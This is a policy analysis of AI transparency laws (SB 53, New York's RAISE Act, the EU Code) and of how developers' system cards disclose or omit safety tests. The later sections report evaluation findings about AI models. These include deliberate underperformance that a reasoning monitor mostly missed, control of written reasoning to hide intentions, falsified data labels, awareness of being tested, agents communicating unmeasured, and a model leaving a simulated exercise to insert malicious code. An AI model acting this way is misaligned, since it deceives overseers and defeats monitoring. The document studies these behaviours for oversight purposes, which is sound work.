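In the same online discussion, another commenter argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Someone replied that the law also requires companies to publish summaries, so they cannot stay completely silent. Both points are right, but the first matters more for skipped tests because the summaries do not have to mention them. A company takes no risk under this ban if it truthfully writes "we planned a volunteer study and did not run it", but it also takes little risk and attracts fewer questions if it writes nothing.

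### What a developer may redact

Section 22757.12(f) of SB 53 and section 1421(5) of the RAISE Act let a developer black out parts of the documents it publishes. The redaction must be necessary for one of these reasons:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with federal or state law.

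The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, though neither act specifies when that period begins. The state laws are stricter about disclosing redactions than the Code, which lets a signatory remove sensitive material from its public summary without expressly requiring it to say what kind.

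The company might fairly argue that publishing exactly how the model disabled its monitoring in the half-finished programming test would weaken the company's security. It could remove those details, but it would have to tell readers that it had done so and why. A notice such as "we have removed technical details of a test in which the model interfered with monitoring" would disclose the result while keeping the method secret.

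The redaction rule does not cover a test the company never ran, because a redaction removes information from a document. The transparency report does not have to mention the volunteer study, so leaving it out is not a redaction. The company therefore owes readers no notice or justification, and this rule does not require it to keep a record of the decision. A company that redacts part of a test it ran has to explain more than one that cancels the test.

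The answer changes if the framework mentions the study. If the company blacks out its promise of a volunteer study in the published framework, claiming that the study's design is a trade secret, it must still keep the promise. It has to comply with the whole framework, including the redacted parts. If it skipped the study, the unredacted copy would be good evidence against it. The public could not see the promise, but they would know from the redaction notice that the company had removed something.

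None of the permitted reasons covers embarrassment or lack of time. A company might claim that its list of planned tests is a trade secret, and a detailed testing plan could well be one. The mere fact that the company cancelled a study is much harder to call a trade secret, because a rival would learn almost nothing useful from it.

The boundary between summarising and redacting is less clear, and no court has drawn it. A company that wants to avoid a redaction notice could leave out the programming test and call the result a summary. A sensible rule would let a summary drop details but not a whole assessment that the law requires it to cover. A company with a good reason to keep the entire test secret would then have to use the redaction rule and publish the notice.

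## Which model updates require a new report

Rules about what a report must cover apply only when a developer owes a report. Companies keep changing their models after release by training them further, giving them new tools, or loosening safeguards that annoyed customers. The state laws largely let each developer decide which of these changes require a new report. The EU Code has more detailed rules, but a company could still try to argue that a long series of small changes never amounts to a big one.

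### "Substantially modified"

The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". New York's act uses the same words. Neither law defines "new" or "substantially modified".

The legislatures let companies decide which modifications are substantial enough to require new disclosures. A large developer must describe in its framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and New York requires that description to be detailed. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, so they don't publish how they decide, but they too must provide a new notice for a substantially modified model.

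This does not let a company define the term however it likes. The duty to publish applies to every frontier developer, including those without a framework, so the term must have a meaning that doesn't depend on any one company's description of it. A court could find that an update was substantial even if it did not count as substantial under the company's own test, though the court would probably give some weight to a reasonable test that the company had published in advance and followed.

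The statutes do little to clarify the phrase's ordinary meaning. Under them, total computing power includes what is used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Because the wording differs, a court might infer that a change can be material enough to count toward that total but still too small to require a report.

It is also unclear whether a company modifies a model if it doesn't train it further. Suppose a developer connects a model to a web browser and hacking tools. The company could argue that the model is the same as before. The state could respond that both laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include the software around the trained network. The state's reading fits the purpose of the laws better, because tools can change what a model can do as much as training can.

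The laws also don't specify which version of a model a company should compare an update with. The "existing frontier model" could be the version on sale just before the update or the version described in the last transparency report. A company that makes ten small changes in a year might call each one insubstantial compared with the version before it, even if the model on sale in December is very different from the one in the January report. Neither law requires the company to correct the January report in the meantime.

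California is unlikely to clarify the phrase soon, because the yearly recommendations from its Department of Technology cover only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's office could define the phrase under its power to add reporting requirements.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It does not contain the phrase "substantially modified".

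Under the document, OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". One example is that "the model's capabilities materially change through further post-training", meaning training after the main run. Another is that the way OpenAI has built the model into its own systems materially increases risk.

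OpenAI applies this rule to models that are "subject to the EU AI Act". It could argue that the rule also meets California's requirement, because the framework treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document. But Californian readers have to infer this. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying that the same test decides when it publishes a new transparency report in the United States.

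Anthropic uses the statutory phrase without explaining it. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) proposes a federal law under which developers would publish system cards at release, "updated if models are substantially modified". For SB 53, Anthropic follows a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The announcement summarises how that framework handles risks, safeguards, security and incidents, but does not mention a test for which model updates require a new report.

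METR's sample framework shows how much more specific a company could be. Its imaginary developer runs quick tests after each phase of post-training, at every doubling of "effective compute", before it gives the model new tools, and before it opens the model to new teams. It repeats the full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access to tools change materially. Deciding whether a change is material still takes judgement, but an outsider could check whether the company ran the quick tests when it promised to. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may from time to time" run such tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

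Companies do not have to use the same test to decide which updates need a new report. Two developers could make the same change to similar models, and one might publish a forty-page report while the other published nothing, even though both followed their frameworks.

### Further training and the computing threshold

An update can also bring a model under the state laws for the first time, because both laws count later training toward the threshold of 10^26 operations.

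Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and releases it. The model is below the threshold, so neither state requires a transparency report. A year later, the company puts another 3×10^25 operations into reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The sum is:

8×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 11×10^25 = 1.1×10^26

The improved model is a frontier model, and the company owes a report when it releases that model. Whether the change was substantial should not matter, because the earlier version was never a frontier model. The company has therefore released a new frontier model, not a modified version of an existing one.

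The company cannot avoid this result by splitting the extra training into several rounds, since the laws count "any subsequent" training. Training separate copies might work. If the company gave one copy 1.5×10^25 operations of training in programming and another the same amount in biology, each would total 9.5×10^25, just under the threshold. The statutes do not expressly say whether training one copy counts toward the other, though the natural reading is that each model has its own total.

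The law is less clear when a company builds on another company's model. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 9.8×10^25 operations and adds 3×10^24, the total is 1.01×10^26, and the result seems to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. The start-up used about 3 per cent of the total, so it would have a good argument that it is not a frontier developer and has no duty to report. The original company trained only the smaller model, so it may have no duty either.

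In the EU, the company in the first example would have faced the question much earlier, because its original model was trained with eight times the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

### When later training belongs to the same model

The state laws leave open when an updated model becomes a new one, but the European Commission has addressed this in its guidelines. In a passage that METR quotes, the Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, whether before or after the model goes on sale, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

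In the EU, a new name or version number does not affect whether a company needs a new Model Report. If a company releases a model in January and a much stronger version in June, and both come from the same pre-training run, the EU treats them as one model. The company has to keep the existing report up to date instead of writing a second one. If the June version comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model and needs its own report, even if it performs no better than the old one.

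This approach prevents a company from escaping its duties by calling a major upgrade a minor release. The guidelines also require providers to assess systemic risk continuously throughout a model's lifecycle, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

Models released before August 2025 have extra time to comply. If every later version counts as the same model, a company could keep improving a model from early 2025 and claim the extra time for each new version. This would be harder to justify for a company that has signed the Code, because it has committed to assessing its models throughout their lifecycle.

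### When the Code requires an updated Model Report

Measure 7.6 of the Code sets the rule for updates. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- one of the conditions that the company itself listed as invalidating its justification has come about;
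- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change materially, for instance through post-training or more computing power for each answer;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, such as a much better method of testing.

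Several of these can happen without any change to the model. If researchers discover a simple way to bring out abilities that earlier tests missed in a certain type of model, a signatory with such a model on the market may have to reassess it and tell the AI Office. The state laws have no equivalent, because they require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or modified model.

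| Change after release | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much better at finding software flaws | Updated Model Report before release of the change | New report if the change is "substantial" |
| The company gives an unchanged model powerful new tools | The same, if the tools change its abilities materially | Unclear whether this modifies the model |
| The company fixes a fault that made the model refuse harmless requests | Probably no immediate update | Probably no report |
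| A new test shows that the original results were too low | Update within a reasonable time | No new report, because the company has deployed nothing new |

The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the company learns of a problem from outside, it has "a reasonable amount of time". If it deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its justification, it must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before the change goes on the market. The full assessment repeats every step from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, except where earlier work still applies.

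The AI Office may receive the updated report after customers get the new version. The company must send the report within five business days of approving it internally, and it can use the same good-faith delay of up to 15 business days as for an original report. In its framework, OpenAI promises an updated report "after completing a systemic risk assessment" but does not say that the assessment or the report will come before release. As a signatory, OpenAI is still committed to the Code's stricter timing.

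### The six-monthly update

A model might change gradually without any one change undermining the company's justification. For their most capable models on the market, the Code therefore also requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The updated report must be based on a full assessment and include a changelog describing how and why the report has changed.

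The company can skip the update for any of three reasons. OpenAI's framework contains its own version of each, and the wording differs.

| Reason for skipping the update | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the same | Its capabilities, tendencies and access to tools "have not changed" | Its capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| A better model is coming | The company will release one in less than a month | The company plans to release one in less than a month |
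| The model is no riskier than an accepted one | True for every systemic risk that the company identified | True of the model, with a reference to the same appendix of the Code |

The word "materially" in the top row matters most. Under the Code, even a small improvement removes this excuse, so the AI Office should hear about modest changes within six months. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could make a series of immaterial improvements without updating the report. OpenAI's document is a public summary, and the full framework that it sends to the AI Office may follow the Code more closely. Even if it does not, OpenAI is still committed to the Code's wording.

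The exception for an imminent release could also cause trouble if a company updates its model every month. The company might claim each time that a slightly more capable version was less than a month away, and never send a report. That argument ought to fail if the Code is read in light of its purpose, as its recitals call for. The natural purpose of the exception is to spare a company from writing a long report on a model that is about to be replaced by a better one with its own report.

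### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 explains when a company may treat a model as no riskier than an accepted "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

The reference model must meet three conditions. First, either it went on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. Second, the company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes if the company built it. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

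The new model then has to pass its own test:

- **Scenarios:** after looking afresh for risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- **Scores:** on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks (tests that are quick to run), the model scores no higher than the reference model, within "a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
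- **Characteristics:** the company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

The conditions on scenarios and characteristics stop a company from relying on scores alone. If an update leaves every score unchanged but lets the model operate a computer by itself, the company would have to consider what people could now do with it. Removing a safeguard could also disqualify a model, even if the update adds no knowledge.

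If a model qualifies, the company need not hire outside evaluators for that risk, give independent researchers free access after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. It can also skip the six-monthly update, but only if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company identified. The rule on public summaries lacks this condition, so a company might claim that a model that qualifies for one risk needs no summary at all. That would be strange, since the summary covers all the risks.

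The company must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

### Three small updates

An invented example shows why the choice of reference model matters. In January, a signatory releases one of its most capable models after a full assessment and sends the AI Office a Model Report. The model scores 60 out of 100 on a hacking benchmark, and the signatory treats differences of up to 2 points as negligible. It then releases three updates, each slightly better than the last.

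| Version | Score | Above the January version | Above the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | | |
| March | 61.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| May | 63 | 3 | 1.5 |
| July | 64.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

If the company compares every update with the January version, only the March update counts as similar on scores. If it compares each update with the version before it, all three count as similar, and so would every later update that gained 1.5 points. After two years of updates every two months, the model would score 78 and still count as similar to the version before it.

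By July, six months have passed since the company sent its report. The July version's scores don't qualify it as similarly safe to the January version, so the company owes the AI Office an updated report based on a full assessment, including outside evaluators for hacking. The company can skip the update if it is allowed to compare the July version with the May version instead, and if the model also qualifies as similarly safe for the other risks.

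The Code allows a company to compare versions of a single model. Its glossary says that in comparisons between models, "model" refers to "a single model version", so the May version could be the reference for July. But because the May version went on the market well after July 2025, it would qualify only if it had completed a full assessment and the AI Office had its Model Report. If the company released the March and May updates with neither a full assessment nor a Model Report, it can't use them as references and has to compare the July version with January's.

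The company has its best chance if it did some of this work. Suppose it assessed the May version, used the March version as a reference to avoid hiring outside evaluators, and sent the AI Office an updated report. It could then argue that the May version had completed the full process, because the Code itself allowed it to skip outside evaluators in this way.

The closing paragraph of Appendix 2 counts against this argument. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident shows that it was more dangerous than the company thought, the company has six months to find another reference or to apply the whole Code to the model that relied on it, "including completing all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This wording implies that a model which used the exemptions has not completed the full process and so cannot be a reference. The company therefore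 cannot build a chain of lightly assessed versions, each serving as the reference for the next.

The better reading is therefore that the predecessor counts as a reference only if the company assessed it fully. On this reading, the company does a full assessment of the July version, which becomes the new reference at 64.5. A September update at 66 would pass, but a November update at 67.5 would not. The Code does not state outright that a similarly safe model may not serve as a reference, and the AI Office could usefully say so in guidance.

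### The allowance for minor increases

The Code also lets the company disregard minor increases in capability that bring no material increase in risk, and the company could argue that the May and July versions qualify. The May version scored 63, which is outside the 2-point margin, but the company might show that the extra 3 points came from easier questions on publicly known flaws, which would add little to what an attacker could do.

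The allowance does not justify the chain, because it also measures the increase against "the safe reference model". The company would have to defend increases of 3 points in May, 4.5 in July and 6 in September as minor. That would get harder each time, especially if the company's own framework put the next level of danger at, say, 65.

Measurement error makes small differences hard to interpret. On a benchmark of 200 questions marked right or wrong, a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent will typically score about 3.5 points above or below that by chance. A measured gain of 1.5 points might reflect no real gain or a real gain of 5 points. The Code requires companies to allow for this uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". A noisy test therefore calls for a lower maximum score for the new model, and a company that raised the maximum because of the noise would be misapplying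 the rule.

Even if the AI Office accepted the chain, Measure 7.6 would eventually require a new assessment. The test is whether anything has undermined the justification in the Model Report, so each update is compared with the last report, however many versions came in between. If the company had written in January that its reasoning held only up to a score of 70, the seventh update, at 70.5, would require a new assessment before release. A company that had given only vague conditions would have more room to keep releasing updates without one.

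### Models from before the Code

Any version that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference without an assessment under the Code. Few models could have met the Code's standards before it existed, and without this exemption companies would have had to retest old models to create a baseline.

This lets gaps in the old testing carry over to the new model. Suppose a company released a model in early 2025 after a few days of checks for biological risk and never let outsiders test it. In 2026 it releases a cheaper model with similar scores. The cheaper model qualifies as similarly safe to the old one, so the company need not hire outside evaluators for it, even though none tested the old one. The AI Office will receive the company's justification, but the old model may have no Model Report showing how limited the original testing was.

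The single-version rule limits the damage from this exemption, because only the version on sale before July 2025 qualifies and later upgrades of the same model do not. The exemption is also of little use for a company's strongest new models, which will normally score well above anything from early 2025, so it will mostly benefit smaller and cheaper models. A regulator that learns of a serious weakness in the old model can also argue that there are now reasonable grounds to doubt that model, which would end its status as a reference.

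### How much testing to repeat

There are good reasons to treat small updates lightly. If each round of testing took 20 business days, the Code's example period, a company that improved its model every two months and repeated every test would spend about half the year testing. Much of that work would confirm results it already had. Qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and testing trivial updates would leave them less time for new models. Heavy duties could also make models less safe if a company delayed fixing a weak safeguard to avoid a month of tests. The Code avoids this last problem because a change that only reduces risk does not undermine the company's justification.

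Quick benchmarks are worst at detecting changes that build up slowly. A written test cannot show that a model has become better at working alone for hours, and a test on which the model already scores near the maximum can show little further improvement. Light treatment of updates also carries forward earlier omissions. If the company cancelled a study with volunteers before the January release, each similarly safe update can rely on the January assessment, and the comparison will not prompt anyone to run the study.

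Light treatment of an update is reasonable as long as the company always compares the updated model with a version it has fully assessed, and someone repeats the full assessment from time to time. Properly read, the Code meets both conditions for the most capable models, through the rule on references and the six-monthly update. Other models have no regular deadline, so the AI Office depends on the company to notice that its old justification no longer holds.

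The state laws guarantee neither condition. But a developer could meet the more important one by promising in its framework, which it is bound to follow, to compare every update with the last version for which it published a transparency report.

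## What developers have disclosed since the laws took effect

Before the new laws took effect, developers reported on their safety testing mainly because they had promised to. Two releases in spring 2025 showed how easily a company could delay a report or decide it didn't owe one.

### Two missing reports in spring 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, or system card, while promoting it as its most capable model yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the promises Google appeared to have broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major models beyond the state of the art, including its safety evaluations. In Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in its risk assessments.

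Google DeepMind told reporters on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. In the card, Google promised a fuller technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

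Google said the release was experimental and told the news site TechCrunch that it would publish the card when the model became generally available, according to *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a retelling of TechCrunch's story. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no card either. Tying the card to general availability could also leave some models without one, because a company may never release them generally. Gemini 2.0 Pro, for example, came out only as an experimental model, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

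OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, only to developers through its API (Willison, 2025, in *GPT-4.1*). The company published no system card and did not plan to. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), although OpenAI claimed the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

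California's law would have made both explanations harder to rely on. Google might have claimed the exception for releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, since it described its experimental releases as a way to gather feedback. That claim looks weak for a model it was promoting to the public as its best.

OpenAI's explanation would have depended on how much computation it used to train the model. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, regardless of how a model compares with the company's newest products. Neither state requires a developer to publish its training computation total, so if a company publishes no report because it considers its model too small, outsiders can't easily check whether it is right.

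### OpenAI's documents from June to September 2026

In 2026, OpenAI published safety documents for minor releases as well as major ones, usually on the day of release. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when a small group of trusted partners got access. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. Under SB 53, a company that waited until general release to publish its report might be too late.

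OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which covers an incremental update, explains that the company ran its safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the model's lowest reasoning setting because that covers the vast majority of use. It ran its capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit. This approach is sensible, but the safety results do not show how the model behaves when a user chooses longer reasoning. Neither state law expressly requires a company to disclose which reasoning settings it used in testing.

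The most detailed of these documents is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI published the card on 3 September, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, and later added appendices for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework, in which "High" is a serious level and "Critical" is more serious.

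| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and publication | 3 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | Astra's rating |
| Cyberattack | Critical | High | Astra's rating |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | Not mentioned |
| Tests that OpenAI openly dropped, replaced or reused | Seven retired tests; biology tests used for chemistry too | No Critical-level biology tests for Luna; Luna left out of a test of control over its own reasoning | Astra's capability tests reused |
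| Gaps without an explanation | No test described for nuclear or radiological weapons, or for mass manipulation | Three of the five self-improvement tests; one cyber test | Self-improvement |
| Outside evaluators | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed red-teaming organisations | None named | Unnamed external red-teamers |
| SB 53 or the EU Code | No mention | No mention | No mention |

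These documents come from one company, so they cannot establish an industry-wide rate or show what Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI disclosed in 2026. They do show how much a developer can disclose about its omissions, and how a reader can find omissions that the developer does not explain.

The card mentions neither law, so readers can't tell which parts OpenAI intends as its California transparency report. The card refers throughout to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the document OpenAI published to comply with SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework. To check whether OpenAI kept its legal promises, a reader has to work out how the two frameworks relate.

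### Tests that OpenAI retired

Companies have good reason to drop a test once every new model scores near the maximum, because such a "saturated" test can no longer show whether one model is more dangerous than another. OpenAI gives this reason for retiring two tests of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads) and two tests of hacking (CVE-Bench and an internal set of capture-the-flag exercises). It also retired a third hacking test, VulnLMP, in favour of newer benchmarks and assessments by its own experts.

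A company could misuse the practice of retiring saturated tests by dropping one just before a new model would have gotten an alarming score on it. Whether that is a concern depends largely on the rating the company then gives the model. The two saturated hacking tests measured whether a model had reached High. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the higher level, so the old tests could not have led to a worse rating.

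OpenAI handled its two retired biology tests more openly, publishing Astra's results one last time alongside the reasons for dropping them:

| Retired test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Old warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which designed protein will bind to its target | 0.0% | 7.6% | 30% |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins better than a free design tool does | 11.27% | 13.7% | 90% |

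In the protein test, the model had to pick from five candidates without being told how many were right. OpenAI found that some interim versions had inferred that only one was right from a label in the test environment that included the phrase "single_true". In the DNA test, other models' predictions served as the correct answers, so a high score might only have shown that Astra could reproduce those models' mistakes. Both results were far below the old warning levels, and retiring the tests did not hide anything alarming.

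The retired tests deserve more scrutiny in AI self-improvement because OpenAI concluded that Astra was below High in that category. OpenAI had replaced two older tests when it launched GPT-5.6. One, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming saturated, and the other contained some problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. In one of the replacements, Astra has to find real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, and it scored 78.05 per cent (32 of 41 bugs). OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but does not give the threshold in the text or say when it was set. If OpenAI set the threshold after seeing the scores, the rating would mean much less.

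### Substitutes for missing tests

OpenAI discloses that it also uses its biology tests to judge chemical weapons risk. It says it prioritizes biological threats because they are potentially more severe, and it treats the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Severity is a reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a model that is weak at biology is also weak at chemistry, since troubleshooting a virus experiment and making a nerve agent require different knowledge.

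OpenAI reports no laboratory study with volunteers on Astra itself. It refers to "previous wet-lab uplift studies" and adds that further studies might change its conclusion. This omission resembles the dropped volunteer study in the invented example of nine tests, but it does less harm because, as a precaution, OpenAI already treats Astra as High. In its framework, High covers help to novices with known threats, the kind of help volunteer studies usually measure. A study could have shown that the High safeguards were unnecessary, but it would be unlikely to reveal a risk that OpenAI had ignored.

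A missing test would matter more for the Critical level, which OpenAI concluded Astra does not reach. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help. For ethical and safety reasons, nobody can test this directly, so OpenAI uses four substitute tests, such as predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. Astra scored below the warning level on all four. OpenAI calls the warning levels preliminary. For three of the tests, it says that choosing a level was difficult and that it surveyed 14 outside experts. It expects to change both the methods and the levels.

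The card has other gaps that OpenAI does not explain. Its capability assessment includes no test for nuclear or radiological weapons, although both state laws include them in their definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI also does not describe a test of whether Astra could manipulate large populations. The state laws do not cover that risk, but the Code, which OpenAI has signed, does. OpenAI may have run both kinds of test and reported the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, but those reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

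OpenAI is more candid about a gap in its tests of how AI agents communicate. During internal testing, it noticed that agents working for the same user in Codex, its programming tool, sometimes communicated with one another. It states that none of its published measurements capture this. An outsider reading only the results could not have known that the behaviour existed or that nobody had measured it.

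OpenAI also published a finding that weakens some of its own results. It instructed Astra to do badly on tests and hide it. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperformed in the real tests, but a low score from Astra is weaker evidence of low ability than one from an earlier model.

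### How much access outside evaluators had

The Astra card's most useful information about shortened tests comes from the outside evaluators. OpenAI names five of them and describes the limits on the work of at least two.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra, including two with high-throughput access to a version with visible reasoning. In one exercise, which involved labelling data in a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17 per cent), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 50.6 per cent of samples. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

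Apollo had three days, far less than the Code's example of 20 business days. That alone does not establish a breach, since Apollo's work was only part of the testing. Readers know how long Apollo had only because OpenAI published it. Under the state laws, another company might have written only that an independent group tested its model for deception and found very little.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could not complete its tests of whether people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, taking actions over many steps. It finished four simpler evaluations and noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no overall claim about whether the model can be monitored. OpenAI ran its own agent tests, but the independent ones are missing.

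AISI also tested what Astra does when a simulated hacking exercise is difficult and the internet seems to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), Astra went outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be, so AISI could not tell how far the results would apply to real systems.

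OpenAI states at the start of the card that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests support the claim, but the card gives no GPT-5.6 Sol figure for this AISI test, so readers can't tell whether the improvement also appeared in the outside test that found the most worrying behaviour. OpenAI may not have had a comparable figure when it published the card.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its capability tests on a version of Astra without the biology restrictions and with OpenAI's safety filters off. In hacking tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Four organisations, which OpenAI did not name, tried to get past Astra's safeguards. OpenAI reports that none found a method that met its criteria for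 a serious bypass.

### Smaller models in the same family

The appendix for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is much shorter than the main card. OpenAI does explain one omission, saying that Luna did not take the biology tests for the Critical level because it "scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all High capability evaluations".

This resembles the Code's comparison with a similarly safe model, but it relies on scores alone, which would not be enough under the Code. OpenAI may have made the fuller comparison in its confidential report.

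The reasoning also assumes that a model that does worse on High-level tests will also do worse on Critical-level ones. OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt this. In one Critical test, models predict how a virus and its host will evolve, and lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.35, while Astra, a newer and generally stronger model, scored 12.58 at best. Still, both were far from the warning level of 9.40, so it would be surprising if Luna had reached it.

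OpenAI explains Luna's absence from another test less fully. This test measures how well a model can control its written reasoning, an ability that could let it hide its intentions from a monitor. OpenAI writes only that it leaves Luna out "in line with previous system cards". Precedent is a poor reason, since Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the three models and many customers may well use it. OpenAI may have reasoned that a weaker model is less able to control its reasoning. GPT-6 Sol controlled its reasoning in 23.2 per cent of cases at one length of reasoning, while Astra did so in 60.9 per cent.

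The appendix omits other tests without comment. The main card includes five tests of AI self-improvement, but the appendix gives results for only two, the debugging test and one on writing efficient code for OpenAI's hardware. It omits the other three, which involve training and improving AI models, and SRE-Bench, a hacking test in which the model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that both models are below High for self-improvement and below Critical for hacking.

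OpenAI may have run these tests and left out the results, or it may never have run them. Under the state laws, leaving out results is more serious than not running the tests, but only if Sol and Luna are frontier models. OpenAI does not publish how much computing power it used to train either model, so the appendix does not show whether they are.

The appendix also names no outside evaluators. If no outsiders tested these models and the state laws apply, OpenAI was required to say so. The larger card that includes the appendix describes outside testing of Astra in detail. OpenAI could argue that this is enough, but the main card gives no indication that outsiders tested Sol or Luna.

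OpenAI also reports scores differently in the main card and the appendix. Models sometimes refuse dangerous questions that they could answer, so for Astra OpenAI gives both a plain score and an adjusted score that counts refusals as correct answers. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra's plain score was 63.33 per cent and its adjusted score was 90 per cent. Only the adjusted score was above the 80 per cent warning level. In the appendix, OpenAI gives Sol a single score of 79.2 per cent on the same test and does not state whether it counts refusals as correct. The omission does not affect Sol's rating, since OpenAI already treats it as High, but it would matter a great deal if the company claimed that a model near a threshold had not reached it.

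### A new product on an unchanged model

It is unclear whether dots count as a substantially modified model under the state laws. The underlying model is still Astra, but each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, carries out recurring work, and can hand tasks to other agents. OpenAI published an appendix for dots on the day it launched them, though California law may not have required it to.

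OpenAI ran new tests for the risks of constant, unsupervised work. In one, dots received 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, none of which succeeded. In another, someone changed a dot's permissions or task scope halfway through, and dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes.

The most informative result comes from OpenAI's test of whether dots kept track of what they had permission to do over long chains of tasks. Each chain had an initial task, several related ones, and a final task. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6 per cent of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 per cent with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches.

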